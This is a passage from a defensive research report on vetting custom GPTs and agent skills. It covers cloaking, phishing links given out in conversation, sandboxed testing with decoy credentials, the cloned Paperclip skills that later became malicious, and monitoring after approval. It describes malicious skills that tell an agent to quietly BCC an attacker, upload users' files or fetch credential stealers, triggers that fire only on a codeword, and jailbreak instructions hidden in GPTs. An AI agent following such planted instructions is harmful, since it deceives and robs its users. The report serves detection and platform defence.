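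Some phishing sites use a technique called cloaking, in which they show security scanners a harmless page and show the phishing page only to likely victims. *PhishParrot* (2025) explains that detectors become less accurate if they keep visiting from the same or known addresses, because they never see the phishing page. It proposes choosing a browser profile for each suspicious site so that the visit looks more like an intended victim's.

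A site may also block the scanner entirely. *PhishLumos* (2025), which describes a system for detecting phishing campaigns, treats a block as a possible sign of cloaking when it occurs with other evidence, such as a particular server address. A block alone is weak evidence, because ordinary websites often block automated visitors. Five of the 439 creator sites that Zhao and colleagues visited blocked their program.

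A site can also stay flagged after its malicious content is removed. When Peng and colleagues replaced their phishing pages with blank ones, the number of malicious labels did not fall, even after repeated scans. A creator who has cleaned up a compromised site may therefore need a person to review it.

### Links that appear only in conversation

The scan of 26,275 domains used public data, so it could not find links that a GPT gave out only in conversation. In January 2024, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues showed in *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* that such a GPT was possible. They built seven GPTs that posed as helpful assistants and attacked their users in different ways.

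In one demonstration, a custom GPT posed as an IT expert. When the user asked for help logging in to Discord, a chat service, the GPT offered a link labelled as login support that led to a fake login page. In another, a psychology assistant made the conversation seem private while sending the user's messages to an outside server through an API. Both were designed to steal information, but only the fake login required the user to leave ChatGPT.

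The researchers then tested two ways for a platform to detect the attacks. They first gave ChatGPT transcripts of the conversations and asked it to find security problems. It flagged every attack except those that stole information. Missing these is a serious gap for link checking, because a conversation with a phishing link can read like ordinary technical help.

ChatGPT did better with the GPTs' instructions, knowledge files and API settings, identifying the attack in every case. However, the researchers report no test on harmless GPTs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. They also acknowledge that their defences cover only simple attacks, in which the creator writes malicious instructions but doesn't try to evade the checks.

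Antebi and colleagues also proposed that ChatGPT show each link's full address instead of clickable text. This would have helped with the fake Discord page, because the label hid the address. It would have helped little with the trading scheme, because users could already see the first domain but not the one it forwarded to. Their other proposals included user ratings, better checks on creators' identities and a warning when an API call contains personal details.

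These demonstrations show what was technically possible when the store opened, not what other creators were doing. OpenAI's defences flagged and removed some of the attempts, but the researchers don't report how many.

### Telling deception from promotion

Many creators use GPTs to attract visitors to their own websites. Zhao and colleagues point out that OpenAI had promised to share revenue but had no clear plan in early 2024, which gave creators a reason to earn money elsewhere. Of the 396 creator sites that worked, 48.7% contained words such as "pricing" or "subscription", and a third mentioned a blog.

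These figures are approximate because the search also counted common words such as "service" and "product", which don't prove that a site sells anything, and the researchers did not translate pages in other languages. Creators who submit their GPTs to an outside catalogue may want publicity more than most creators do. Still, links to paid products are too common to be a useful warning sign.

A link is deceptive when it misleads users about where they are going or whom they are dealing with. A recipe assistant's link to a page that asks for users' email passwords is deceptive even if the creator owns the domain. The reviewer should compare the page with what users were led to expect and check whether it asks for login details for a service the creator doesn't run.

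A link can break the rules even when it isn't deceptive. For example, an agent may openly send users to a gambling site. The reviewer then has to judge the site under the platform's content policy.

### Checking a link from start to finish

A reviewer can combine these checks in five steps:

1. Collect every address from the description, profile, instructions and knowledge files, and from the agent's answers during testing.
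2. Follow each link in a real browser and record every address along the way. The last page may be a decoy. In one campaign covered by *PhishLumos*, a suspicious address forwarded the scanner to a genuine official website, and the mismatch between the two domains gave the campaign away.
3. Check every address in the chain, and submit the full link for a new scan. Peng and colleagues found that phishing pages behind a link shortener still received 12 malicious labels each, about as many as without one. In the trading case, VirusTotal's report on the first domain was clean, perhaps because Shen and colleagues looked up domains instead of submitting full links.
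4. Group agents that share a listed or final domain, and review each group together. Unlike a review of one creator's listings, this can connect accounts that look unrelated but lead to the same site. A shared hosting company is much weaker evidence, since one Amazon network hosted 114 of the domains that Zhao and colleagues studied.
5. Scan again after a week or two, when vendors have had time to examine a new site, and keep rescanning at intervals because the owner can change the page after approval.

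If the reviewer still can't tell what the link will show users, the platform can hide it and leave the agent available while the creator explains, since an agent such as a study planner or a logo maker can usually work without sending users to another site.

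## Testing the agent by running it

Some evidence exists only while an agent is running, such as a link that a GPT gives out in conversation or code that a skill downloads after installation. Running the agent can reveal both, but the tester still has to work out who caused the behaviour. A test that finds nothing may only mean that the tester never created the right conditions.

### What a recorded conversation shows

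Shen and colleagues built a browser extension that opened a GPT's page, typed in a question and saved every message sent in the background. They used it to ask 1,314 misused GPTs the suggested opening questions. The resulting 4,579 conversations contained 28,464 messages, or about six each.

The GPTs used no tools in 73.5% of the recorded conversations, only OpenAI's built-in tools in 25.3%, and an external API in about 1%. Shen and colleagues describe 79.91% of the GPTs as working without any tools, but some of these used a tool in another conversation. A conversation without tools involves no outside server to check, so the reviewer has to look at the GPT's instructions and answers.

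Recording a conversation also reveals the titles and sizes of the knowledge files, which appear in the first message but not in the public data. File titles in misused GPTs were more likely to mention things like hacking. One GPT that offered to get text past AI detectors opened a knowledge file and fetched an advertisement from an outside service, neither of which was evident from its listing.

The GPTs did not always work as advertised. In conversations without tools, those advertised for hate speech answered only 46% of their opening questions, while those advertised for malware answered 84%. The model's own safeguards can block what a creator intended, so a refusal doesn't show that the creator meant well. The same GPT might answer a differently worded question, or start answering after OpenAI changes the underlying model.

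### How many questions a tester can ask

Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 GPTs and had four accounts, each of which could send 40 prompts every three hours, or 320 a day. Asking every GPT one question would take about 6.5 years with one account, or about 1.6 years with all four. They estimated roughly four to six years, which is closer to the figure for one account.

One question is also a very weak test. Asking each GPT five questions would take four accounts about eight years. The researchers therefore tested only GPTs whose listings already revealed violations, although dynamic testing would be most useful for the others.

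A platform can set its own limits, and writing questions and judging answers costs little. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on this for 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about $9,700. These figures exclude the computing cost of the GPTs' own answers. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25 per GPT, which would come to more than $900,000 for the whole collection.

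OpenAI offers no programming interface for talking to GPTs, which is another obstacle for outside researchers. Rodriguez and colleagues automated the ChatGPT website instead, which they acknowledge violated OpenAI's terms of service.

### Asking questions that invite a violation

A creator's suggested opening questions are a poor test of a disguised agent, since the creator can choose harmless ones. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote their own questions and used a language model to judge the answers:

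1. GPT-4o read each GPT's name and description and wrote questions that invited it to break a particular rule. A question for a cybersecurity GPT might ask for help with monitoring someone who had not consented.
2. A program put five of these questions to the GPT through the website.
3. GPT-4o compared each answer with an expanded version of OpenAI's rule, which spelled out what counted as a violation.
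4. The researchers counted a GPT as violating the rule if at least one of its five answers did.

By this measure, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) broke a rule. The researchers had used keywords to find GPTs in three areas (romance, cybersecurity and academic work), so this is not an estimate for the whole store.

The judge had an F1 score of 0.975, but the researchers measured it on only 40 answers, all labelled by one person. The judge got 39 right. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%.

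Small errors also add up when one bad answer fails a GPT. If the judge wrongly marked 2.5% of acceptable answers as violations, a GPT with five acceptable answers would still fail about 12% of the time. The real error rate was probably lower, at least for cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed. Even if every one of those failures was a false alarm, the error rate would be about 1.5% per answer.

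The researchers also wrote indirect questions, which used stories or role-play, but left them out of the main study. Three of them had labelled a trial set of 30 answers, half of them to indirect questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.826 for direct questions and 0.126 for indirect ones. When people disagree this much about whether a piece of fiction breaks a rule, their labels aren't a reliable standard for checking an automatic judge.

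Wording matters even for direct questions. One cybersecurity GPT gave technical guidance on monitoring tools but refused when the request mentioned that the users had not consented. When the researchers left out that detail, it gave guidance again. A tester should therefore ask about the same forbidden task in several ways.

A bigger weakness is that the questions came from the listing. If a creator describes a phishing assistant as a houseplant adviser, a model given only the description will probably generate questions about houseplants. A platform can write better questions because it also has the instructions and knowledge files. It could also test every GPT with a standard set of forbidden requests, regardless of its listing.

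### Whether the creator or the model is responsible

One popular academic GPT offered only to search and summarise documents, but wrote a complete university essay when asked. Ordinary ChatGPT may write the essay too, so this alone doesn't show that the GPT is a hidden essay-writing service. To find out how often the underlying model explained such behaviour, Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to the base models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4, and those for GPT-4o were almost identical.

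| | GPT-4 broke the rule | GPT-4 followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom GPT broke the rule** | 348 | 34 |
| **Custom GPT followed the rule** | 14 | 292 |

For 348 (91%) of the 382 custom GPTs that broke a rule, the base model, GPT-4, also broke it when asked the same questions. Only the other 34 gave any sign that the creator had made the model less compliant, and some of these may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on another day. In 14 cases GPT-4 did worse than the custom GPT.

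A tester should run the same questions on the base model, preferably more than once, before blaming the creator for an agent's answers. Even if the base model gives similar answers, the creator may still have broken the platform's rules. OpenAI prohibited GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", so a GPT advertised as a virtual girlfriend broke the rules by its purpose, even if ordinary ChatGPT would play the same role.

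Behaviour that the base model never shows is much better evidence against a creator than behaviour it shares with the custom GPT. Several romantic GPTs gave users links to outside services with similar chatbots, while the base models did not. When Shen and colleagues asked how to cross borders without legal permission, one GPT answered but GPT-4o did not. They then extracted the GPT's instructions and found a jailbreak prompt. They recommend that platforms regularly test suspicious GPTs with forbidden questions and look for any that behave worse than the base model.

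Tests that use jailbreaks written by the tester are harder to interpret. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, sent the same jailbreak prompts to 14,904 GPTs and eight OpenAI models. The base models were generally more secure, but had some of the same weaknesses. The researchers got 91.22% of the GPTs to produce phishing content. This shows how easily a malicious user could misuse a GPT, but it is very weak evidence of what its creator intended.

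### Running a skill in isolation

A skill can act on the user's computer, so the conversation is only part of the evidence. The tester also needs to record the files the skill opens, the programs it starts and the servers it contacts. Liu and colleagues did this in January 2026 for the suspicious skills among the 98,380 they had collected.

They first searched every skill's text and code for 14 patterns, such as collecting passwords or downloading and running a script. A language model helped to find harmful instructions written in ordinary language. This static check flagged 4,287 skills, and each of these went through a dynamic test:

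1. The researchers put the skill in an isolated container, a restricted environment separate from the rest of the machine. Monitoring software recorded its network traffic, its use of files and its requests to the operating system.
2. They added decoy credentials, such as fake API keys. If a skill sent one of these to an outside server, the researchers had evidence of the theft without risking a real account.
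3. They ran the skill through its documented commands and with inputs written by a language model. The inputs covered typical, unusual and hostile uses, and each skill ran three to five times.
4. They stopped execution after 60 seconds.
5. If the recording showed a warning sign, two researchers reviewed the skill separately. They read the logs and the code, compared the documentation with the observed behaviour, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

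The warning signs included a decoy credential leaving the container, a connection to an undocumented domain, hidden code that the skill decoded as it ran, and an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights. The researchers confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 | – |
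| Suspicious text or code | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Warning sign while running | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | 20.6% |

Of the skills with a warning sign, 605, or about four in five, did not end up on the confirmed list. According to Liu and colleagues, most of these were harmless security tools, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences. A credential manager has to open credential files, so a monitor that only watches for this will flag it every time.

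In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also left the final decision to people. A static check of 66,157 skills from ClawHub flagged 2,473 candidates. They ran the candidates with made-up files and fake credentials, reviewed recordings of the runs alongside the code, and confirmed 627 as malicious.

### What running a skill adds to reading it

Liu and colleagues found an almost exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The creator had added three lines to make the agent run a backup script, which uploaded the user's file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine on its own, and many legitimate programs upload files. But a tester who runs the skill on a dummy presentation can see the upload and ask why a presentation tool sends the file to that server.

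In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much a recording of a skill running helps an automated reviewer. They gave the same reviewer different information about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Given only each skill's contents, it caught 54 of the malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms. Given a recording as well, it caught 63 and raised five false alarms. Adding static scan results raised the number caught to 68, still with five false alarms.

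The drop in false alarms makes sense because text can look dangerous even when the program does nothing unusual. However, Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once, for up to 300 seconds, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

Liu and colleagues watched for decoy credentials leaving the container, whereas Truong-Le and colleagues had a language model operate each skill and told it to skip dangerous actions and record what it had skipped. This is safer, but the reviewer has to read the record carefully. If the model writes that it refused to send a password, it did not send one. The refusal is still evidence of what the creator wanted the agent to do if the reviewer can find the instruction in the skill's own files.

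An automated reviewer can still misinterpret a good recording. One of the five false alarms was a skill for looking up research. It used the software vendor's own installation script and needed an API key to reach its service. The recording didn't confirm any malicious behaviour, but the reviewer gave it a risk score of 92 out of 100.

The tester may also have caused the behaviour. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) count a skill as malicious only if the log contains harmful behaviour that they can attribute to the skill. They tested skills with both ordinary and hostile prompts. After a hostile exchange, an agent with a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu scheduled ten jobs in 29 seconds, each set to run every minute.

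The log is good evidence that this happened, but the hostile prompts may have mattered more than the skill. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model that may have been easier to mislead than current ones. To blame the skill's creator, a tester would need to send the same prompts to the same agent without the skill, much like comparing a GPT with its base model.

### Behaviour that the documentation leaves out

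Of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, 115 (73.2%) did something that their public descriptions gave no reason to expect. Liu and colleagues call this a "shadow feature", and counted it only when two researchers independently agreed that a reader could not have inferred it from the documentation. The undocumented behaviours broke down as follows:

- **Contacting an undocumented network address:** 47.2%
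- **Acting only under certain conditions:** 18.4%
- **Running code written to be hard to read:** 11.0%
- **Following instructions in comments or other markup:** 6.7%
- **Other behaviour, such as silently changing files:** 16.7%

In one case, an email skill contained instructions for the agent to BCC the attacker on messages and not mention it. The user would see only that the email had been sent. A tester who sends a message from a dummy account and checks the full list of recipients would find the extra address.

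Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing documentation with behaviour is the most productive way to find malicious skills. Only 15 of the 157 malicious skills contained code written to be hard to read, so a scanner that looked for it would miss most of them. The length of the main file had practically no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities, so it was no help either. Undocumented network addresses are also easy to check automatically. A program can list every server the skill contacted and remove those that the documentation mentions, leaving a short list for a person to investigate.

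The comparison still can't identify malicious skills by itself. The study doesn't include a figure for how many harmless skills have undocumented behaviour, so the signal's precision is unknown. Honest developers often write poor documentation, even if, as Liu and colleagues argue, they have no reason to hide what a skill does. One publisher also made 85 of the 157 skills from a template, so the 73.2% partly reflects that publisher's habits.

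The other 42 malicious skills had only documented behaviour. A creator can openly tell the agent to download and run a dangerous program, and the documentation will then match the behaviour.

The researchers also report that undocumented behaviour rose from 0% in the least sophisticated skills to 100% in the most sophisticated. They used undocumented behaviour to define those levels, so the increase isn't independent evidence that skilled attackers hide more.

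### Triggers that never fired

Some harmful code runs only when a condition is met. One skill in the study downloaded a second program only if, for example, it had administrator rights, the computer's name suggested a company's live system, or the time was outside office hours. Two others waited for a particular codeword. A 60-second test in an ordinary container could easily miss such behaviour.

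To estimate how much they had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious. They sorted them into three groups:

| Classification | Share | Approximate number in the sample | Scaled to all 4,130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that did not fire during the test | 93.2% | 385 | 3,850 |
| Legitimate security tool | 4.9% | 20 | 200 |
| Missed attack | 1.9% | 8 | 78 |

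The missed attacks stored something in one session and used it in a later one, so the researchers could not have caught them by watching a single session. The estimate of 78 missed skills is rough because it depends on about eight skills, and the true number could plausibly be from 35 to 155. If the estimate is right, the process caught 157 of about 235 malicious skills, or two thirds, not counting the dormant ones.

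The 93.2% is much harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues call these skills "dormant malware" in their analysis of missed cases. If they are right, about 95% of the skills flagged by the static check were malicious, and the dynamic test found fewer than 4% of the malicious ones. But they ran the dynamic test because the static check could not reliably tell malicious skills from harmless ones.

The figure also fits poorly with their statement that most of the 605 skills with an unconfirmed warning sign were benign. All 605 are among the 4,130, so at least 303 skills in that group were harmless, but the sample suggests that only about 200 were legitimate tools. Sampling error could just about explain the difference, but only if almost none of the other 3,525 skills were harmless.

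More likely, the reviewers classified a skill as dormant if it contained suspicious code that had not run, without establishing that the code would do harm. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues write more cautiously that the 4,130 include "an unknown number" of dormant threats. So the 93.2% is best read as the share of skills that the test left unresolved.

Longer tests would resolve some of these cases and would be practical to run. If Liu and colleagues' 64-core server ran 64 skills at a time, it could test each of the 4,287 suspicious skills for a full hour in less than three days. To catch attacks that need a second session, the tester can keep the container's files and the agent's memory and run the skill again.

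Even running the agent for an hour won't trigger code that runs only after it receives a codeword. Since reviewers can inspect a skill's files, they can search them for such conditions and recreate them in the container, for example by changing the clock or the machine's name. If a reviewer finds a condition but can't recreate it, the code that depends on it remains untested, and the skill should not get a clean result. With a GPT, only the platform can reliably search the instructions for a codeword.

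## Monitoring after approval and removing offenders

Even a thorough test covers only the version the reviewer ran. After approval, a creator can update the agent or change what an outside server returns. If the agent is removed, the creator can come back under a new listing. Researchers have documented all three, but know much less about how often they happen.

### Updates that turn a clean skill malicious

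On 7 August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned skills on Skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had reached "1.7 million downloads". The original account is Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, which gives this sequence for 2026:

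- **2 July:** The creator set up an organisation on GitHub with a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire public repository.
- **5 July:** The copied skills began to collect installs on Skills.sh. Their files were identical to the genuine ones.
- **6 July:** The creator added malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skills alone.
- **11 July:** The creator added a set-up document to the skills that directed agents to download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. The leading skill ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day.
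- **1 August:** Zenity noticed the skills while preparing to test a large batch for a conference talk.
- **2 August:** Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

A reviewer who approved the skills on 5 July would have been right. The malicious version then stayed up for about three weeks.

The 1.7 million figure counts installs across the whole family of skills, and Zenity doesn't know how many people they represent. Several of the skills had counters near 300,000. If people usually installed the whole set, the total would correspond to roughly 300,000 installations of that set, and one person or automated system could account for many of them. Installing a skill also didn't cause the theft by itself, since the agent still had to follow the malicious instructions or run the altered software.

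The same creator put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Outsiders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The packages contained the harmful code, while the skills only told agents where to get it, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that the skills could have been caught sooner, and that few people were checking skills already on the registry.

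Most updates are presumably innocent. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Six months later, 43% had a new version. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) traced 84,200 skills on GitHub through about 751,000 changes, roughly nine per skill. It included only skills with more than three changes, so this average is too high for skills in general, and most skills changed little even in this group. Neither study measured how many updates were malicious, but both show that a platform can't treat an update as suspicious in itself.

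### Changes on someone else's server

A creator can change how an agent behaves after approval without updating it, if the agent gets some of its content from outside. In June 2026 a security firm demonstrated that such content could change after a skill had passed review (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had the same problem years earlier. Amazon reviews each Alexa skill, or voice app, before publication. When someone speaks to a skill, Amazon interprets the words and sends a structured request to the developer's server, which supplies the reply. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) found that developers had to repeat the review if they changed a skill's settings, but not if they changed the code on the server.

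To test whether a skill could be changed after approval, the researchers published a trip-planning skill. Once Amazon had approved it, they changed the server code so that the skill asked for the user's phone number, supposedly to text the itinerary. Amazon had never reviewed that question. The researchers collected no user data, and their experiment shows only that the change was possible. A later study cites a customer's complaint about a skill that had worked properly before it started asking for a phone number, but one complaint doesn't establish what the developer intended.

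A GPT with an external API has much the same design. OpenAI's daily scans of plugin servers could miss a server that kept its tool descriptions but changed what it returned.

### Removals after outside reports

Platforms have removed many offenders after someone reported them. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone by 25 September. Removals were otherwise fairly steady over the eight months of data, so the report very probably caused this spike. The researchers write that OpenAI took down "thousands" of misused GPTs, but 1,316 is the only count they give. They reported another 247 in November and were still waiting for a reply when they submitted the paper.

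Registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed by running them. The researchers take this as independent validation of their findings, but it is weak validation because a registry might remove a reported skill as a precaution without examining it. It is also unclear why 488 GPTs remained after two weeks. OpenAI may have been slow to act or may have disagreed that they broke the rules.

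Both results show that platforms respond to reports, not that they prevent abuse. Many of the GPTs had been in the store for months before the researchers reported them. Poe and FlowGPT responded less well, leaving up about three quarters of the jailbroken agents that Lin and colleagues had reported. *Technical Report* (2026), an analysis of 3,984 skills, found that at least eight confirmed malicious skills were still public on ClawHub when it was published.

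Removal is more effective for GPTs than for skills. OpenAI can stop everyone from using a GPT at once, but an installed skill stays on the user's computer. TechRadar points out that people who installed the fake Paperclip skills had to delete them by hand, and Zenity Labs warns that copies may survive in other repositories and registries. A registry therefore needs a way to warn people who have already installed a skill, as well as to delist it.

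### Creators who came back

Shen and colleagues also found five accounts that published a new misused GPT after an earlier one had disappeared. One belonged to the creator who dropped the word "JAILBROKEN" from a GPT's title. The original disappeared around 31 July 2024, and the creator published the replacement on 3 August.

Five is a minimum. The researchers treated each account as a separate creator, so they would have missed anyone who returned under a new one. They would also have missed a creator who came back with a harmless-looking listing. Their data ended only about four weeks after the large removal in September, so most of the affected creators had little time to return before it ended.

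Removing one listing can also leave a nearly identical one in place. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, in February 2026 ClawHub removed a malicious skill that posed as the registry's own tool. Snyk then found a variant under almost the same name, with nearly 100 installs. The variant may have been published before the removal, but ClawHub had not caught it.

### Testing published agents again

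Repeated testing and similarity search have the most direct evidence of the remedies that researchers and platforms have proposed. Amazon now tests Alexa skills again after publication. In *Alexa, is the skill always safe?*, Le, Zhao and colleagues (2024) published eight harmless skills, then changed the skills' servers so that the skills openly asked for personal information they didn't need. Amazon removed all eight after about a week. It left up another five whose requests fitted their purpose, which suggests that its tests considered what each skill was for. But some other changed skills survived, so periodic tests don't catch everything.

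How long a bad change stays up depends on how often the platform tests and how reliable each test is. Suppose the platform tests every *T* days, and each test has a probability *p* of catching the change. If the change happens at a random time and the tests are independent, it stays up on average for:

T/2 + T(1 − p)/p days

If weekly tests catch every bad change, a change goes undetected for 3.5 days on average. If each test catches only half of them, the average rises to 10.5 days, but running the same test daily cuts it to 1.5. A platform can therefore make up for a mediocre test by running it often, but only if the misses are due to chance, because repeating a test doesn't help it catch a change it can't recognise.

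For skills, the test has to cover the whole package. The main files of the fake Paperclip skills described legitimate tasks, and the harmful instructions were in the set-up document, which an agent opened only when it needed to install or start the software.

The platform also has to act on what it finds. Li and colleagues rescanned 1,279 skills that relied on outside software with known security flaws. After six months, 88.7% of the flaws they could check were still there, and skill authors had fixed only 1.7% by updating or removing the software. These flaws were accidental, so the result is not evidence about malicious creators, but it does show that rescanning achieves little if the platform leaves the repair to the author.

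Le and colleagues also built a system that checks Alexa skills while people use them. When a skill asks for personal information, the system looks for a declared permission and then for a reason in the skill's description. If it finds neither, it warns the user. The language model that compares requests with descriptions was 99.0% accurate, though on a validation set of only about 89 skills. Of 637 skills that asked for personal information, the system classified 141 (22%) as suspicious.

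This approach doesn't depend on the platform testing at the right moment. OpenAI could do something similar for external APIs, since API responses pass through ChatGPT before users see them. But Le and colleagues checked only for requests for personal information, so their results don't show how well a live check would detect other harmful content.

### Fixed versions

A user or company can also keep the version that a reviewer approved and refuse automatic updates. A version is usually identified by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files. If anyone changes the files, the hash changes.

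Monitoring after approval is needed because users may not know about an update. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, notes that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Anthropic recommends fixed versions for skills that organisations deploy through its API, but none of these sources measures how many attacks fixed versions prevent.

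In the Paperclip case, they would have protected people who installed the skills before 11 July and kept that version. Most installs came later. On 11 July, the registry's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills. Even if the family had gained that many on each of the seven days from 5 July, more than 80% of the 1.7 million installs would have come after the change. Those users would have pinned the malicious version.

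Even when a skill's version is fixed, an outside server can change what it returns to the skill, and the skill may still download the latest version of other software. Li and colleagues found that 69.6% of ClawHub skills with a JavaScript package file had no lock file, which records the exact versions to install. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) adds that a publisher's signature on a fixed release confirms where the release came from, but not what it does with users' data.

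Users of a fixed version miss later security repairs, which is the usual objection to using one. They may miss little with skills at present, because skill authors rarely repaired the flaws that Li and colleagues tracked. A company that uses a fixed version still has to check from time to time whether a newer one is safer.

### Review of updates

Fixed versions are more useful if someone reviews each update before users receive it. OpenAI requires this review for changes to a plugin's skills but has not published how many bad updates it catches.

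The reviewer can compare the new version with the approved one and read only the differences. In the Paperclip case, the change on 11 July included seven copies of the same document, each with an instruction to download and run a program. A reviewer who read only that change would have had a good chance of noticing the instruction.

Screening every update looks manageable. If 43% of ClawHub's skills had at least one new version in six months, there were at least 20,900 or so updates, or about 115 a day. The true number is higher because some skills change several times. Judging by the costs of the registry scans described earlier, a language model could screen 115 skills for about ten cents, so the main expense would be paying people to check its warnings.

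Reviewers shouldn't rely on a creator's explanation of an update, or skip the review because a note says the update "improves security". Huang and colleagues compared security scans from before and after changes that apparently had a security purpose. Only a small fraction of these changes lowered the reported risk, though some of the others may have been improvements that the scanner couldn't detect.

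### Creator reputation

Shen and colleagues recommend that platforms track creators' behaviour and penalise repeat offenders. They did not test such a system, but their data allow a rough estimate of how much it could achieve.

Of the creators of misused GPTs, 92.35% made only one, so they had no earlier offence that could have warned OpenAI. The other 125 creators made 542 of the 2,051 misused GPTs. If OpenAI had permanently blocked each of them after their first misused GPT, it would have prevented at most 417, or about 20% of the total. The actual reduction would probably have been smaller, because a creator who published a batch within hours could have finished before anyone reviewed the first.

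Reputation could matter more for skills, since a single publisher made more than half of the malicious ones that Liu and colleagues confirmed. But bans and reputation systems need reliable identity checks, because a banned publisher could otherwise easily open another account. Lentzsch and colleagues published Alexa skills under the names of companies such as Microsoft and Samsung, although Amazon stopped them when they tried Philips.

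Trusting creators with good reputations carries a different risk. The fake Paperclip skills had already collected installs when they became malicious, so a system that treated popularity as a sign of trustworthiness would have rated them safer. Platforms would do better to use a creator's record to decide how soon to review an update than to let well-regarded creators skip review.

### Similarity search across listings

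A platform can catch some returning creators by comparing new agents with the ones it has removed. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could help by measuring how similar two skills are. It separately compares the header, written instructions and code in each skill's main file, then combines these measurements with a comparison of the full text and layout to give a score from 0 to 1.

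The researchers tested the tool on 300 pairs of skills, half of them copies or adaptations. It found 139 of the 150 related pairs and wrongly matched seven unrelated pairs, for an F1 score of 0.939. They had chosen the cut-off on the same pairs, so this score is slightly inflated. When they repeated the test with 450 pairs, F1 fell to 0.886. On the original set, the tool found every copy with small or moderate edits, and 46 of the 57 that had been thoroughly rewritten. It would probably have matched a skill that returned with one word missing from its title.

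Similarity is a poor sign of malice, however, because copying is common. When the researchers ran the tool on 137,470 skills with a stricter cut-off, 66.8% had at least one close match, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. Following matches from one skill to the next is even less useful, since it put 61,651 skills into a single group.

The researchers also decoded the installation commands in the skills and found 22 skills, under three accounts, that ran malware from a known campaign. The tool found close relatives of these skills, but only three contained the malware, and most were versions of the same legitimate skill without it. A reviewer therefore has to check each match for the harmful part before removing any skill.

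The tool would have had trouble with the fake Paperclip skills because it reads only the main file, and the harmful instructions were in another document. A registry could compare the other files too, and could start by looking for matches to skills it has removed, which would produce far fewer matches than comparing every skill with every other. Zhu and colleagues did not test either change or try the tool on GPTs.

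### Published safety reports

Shen and colleagues also recommend that OpenAI regularly publish safety reports on the GPT Store. This proposal is the least tested. A report wouldn't stop a malicious agent by itself, but it could show whether the other measures work.

Outsiders can see that a GPT has disappeared, but they usually can't tell whether OpenAI removed it or the creator withdrew it. A useful report would separate those cases and show how many offending GPTs the platform found itself, how many were reported by others, and how long each group had been online. It would also count the creators who returned under new accounts. OpenAI may be able to recognise some of them from billing details, which outside researchers can't see.

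## Judging detectors and published counts

A safety report is useful only if readers can tell what its figures measure, and published figures are easy to misread. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious, while Rodriguez and colleagues found that 58.7% of GPTs broke a rule. Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. Detector test results are also easy to misread, since a tool can score well on a benchmark and still give a registry's reviewers far more false alarms than they can handle.

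### When bad items are rare

Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills, 160 of which are malicious, about the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed. Suppose also that a tool catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Harmless | 998 | 98,842 | 99,840 |
| Total | 1,142 | 98,858 | 100,000 |

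The tool's precision is 144 out of 1,142, or 12.6%, so about seven flags in eight are wrong. Harmless skills outnumber malicious ones by 624 to 1, and 1% of a very large group is still a lot of skills. In general:

precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

Here *r* is the recall, *f* is the share of harmless skills that the tool flags, and *p* is the share of all skills that are malicious.

Better recall barely improves precision here. A tool that caught all 160 malicious skills would have a precision of 13.8%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 22.4%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is useless here because a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.84% accurate.

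A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an independent tool with the same error rates examined the 1,142 flagged skills, it would flag about 130 malicious ones and only ten harmless ones. In practice, though, two scanners tend to make mistakes on the same skills, such as credential managers.

### A benchmark of skills that misbehave when run

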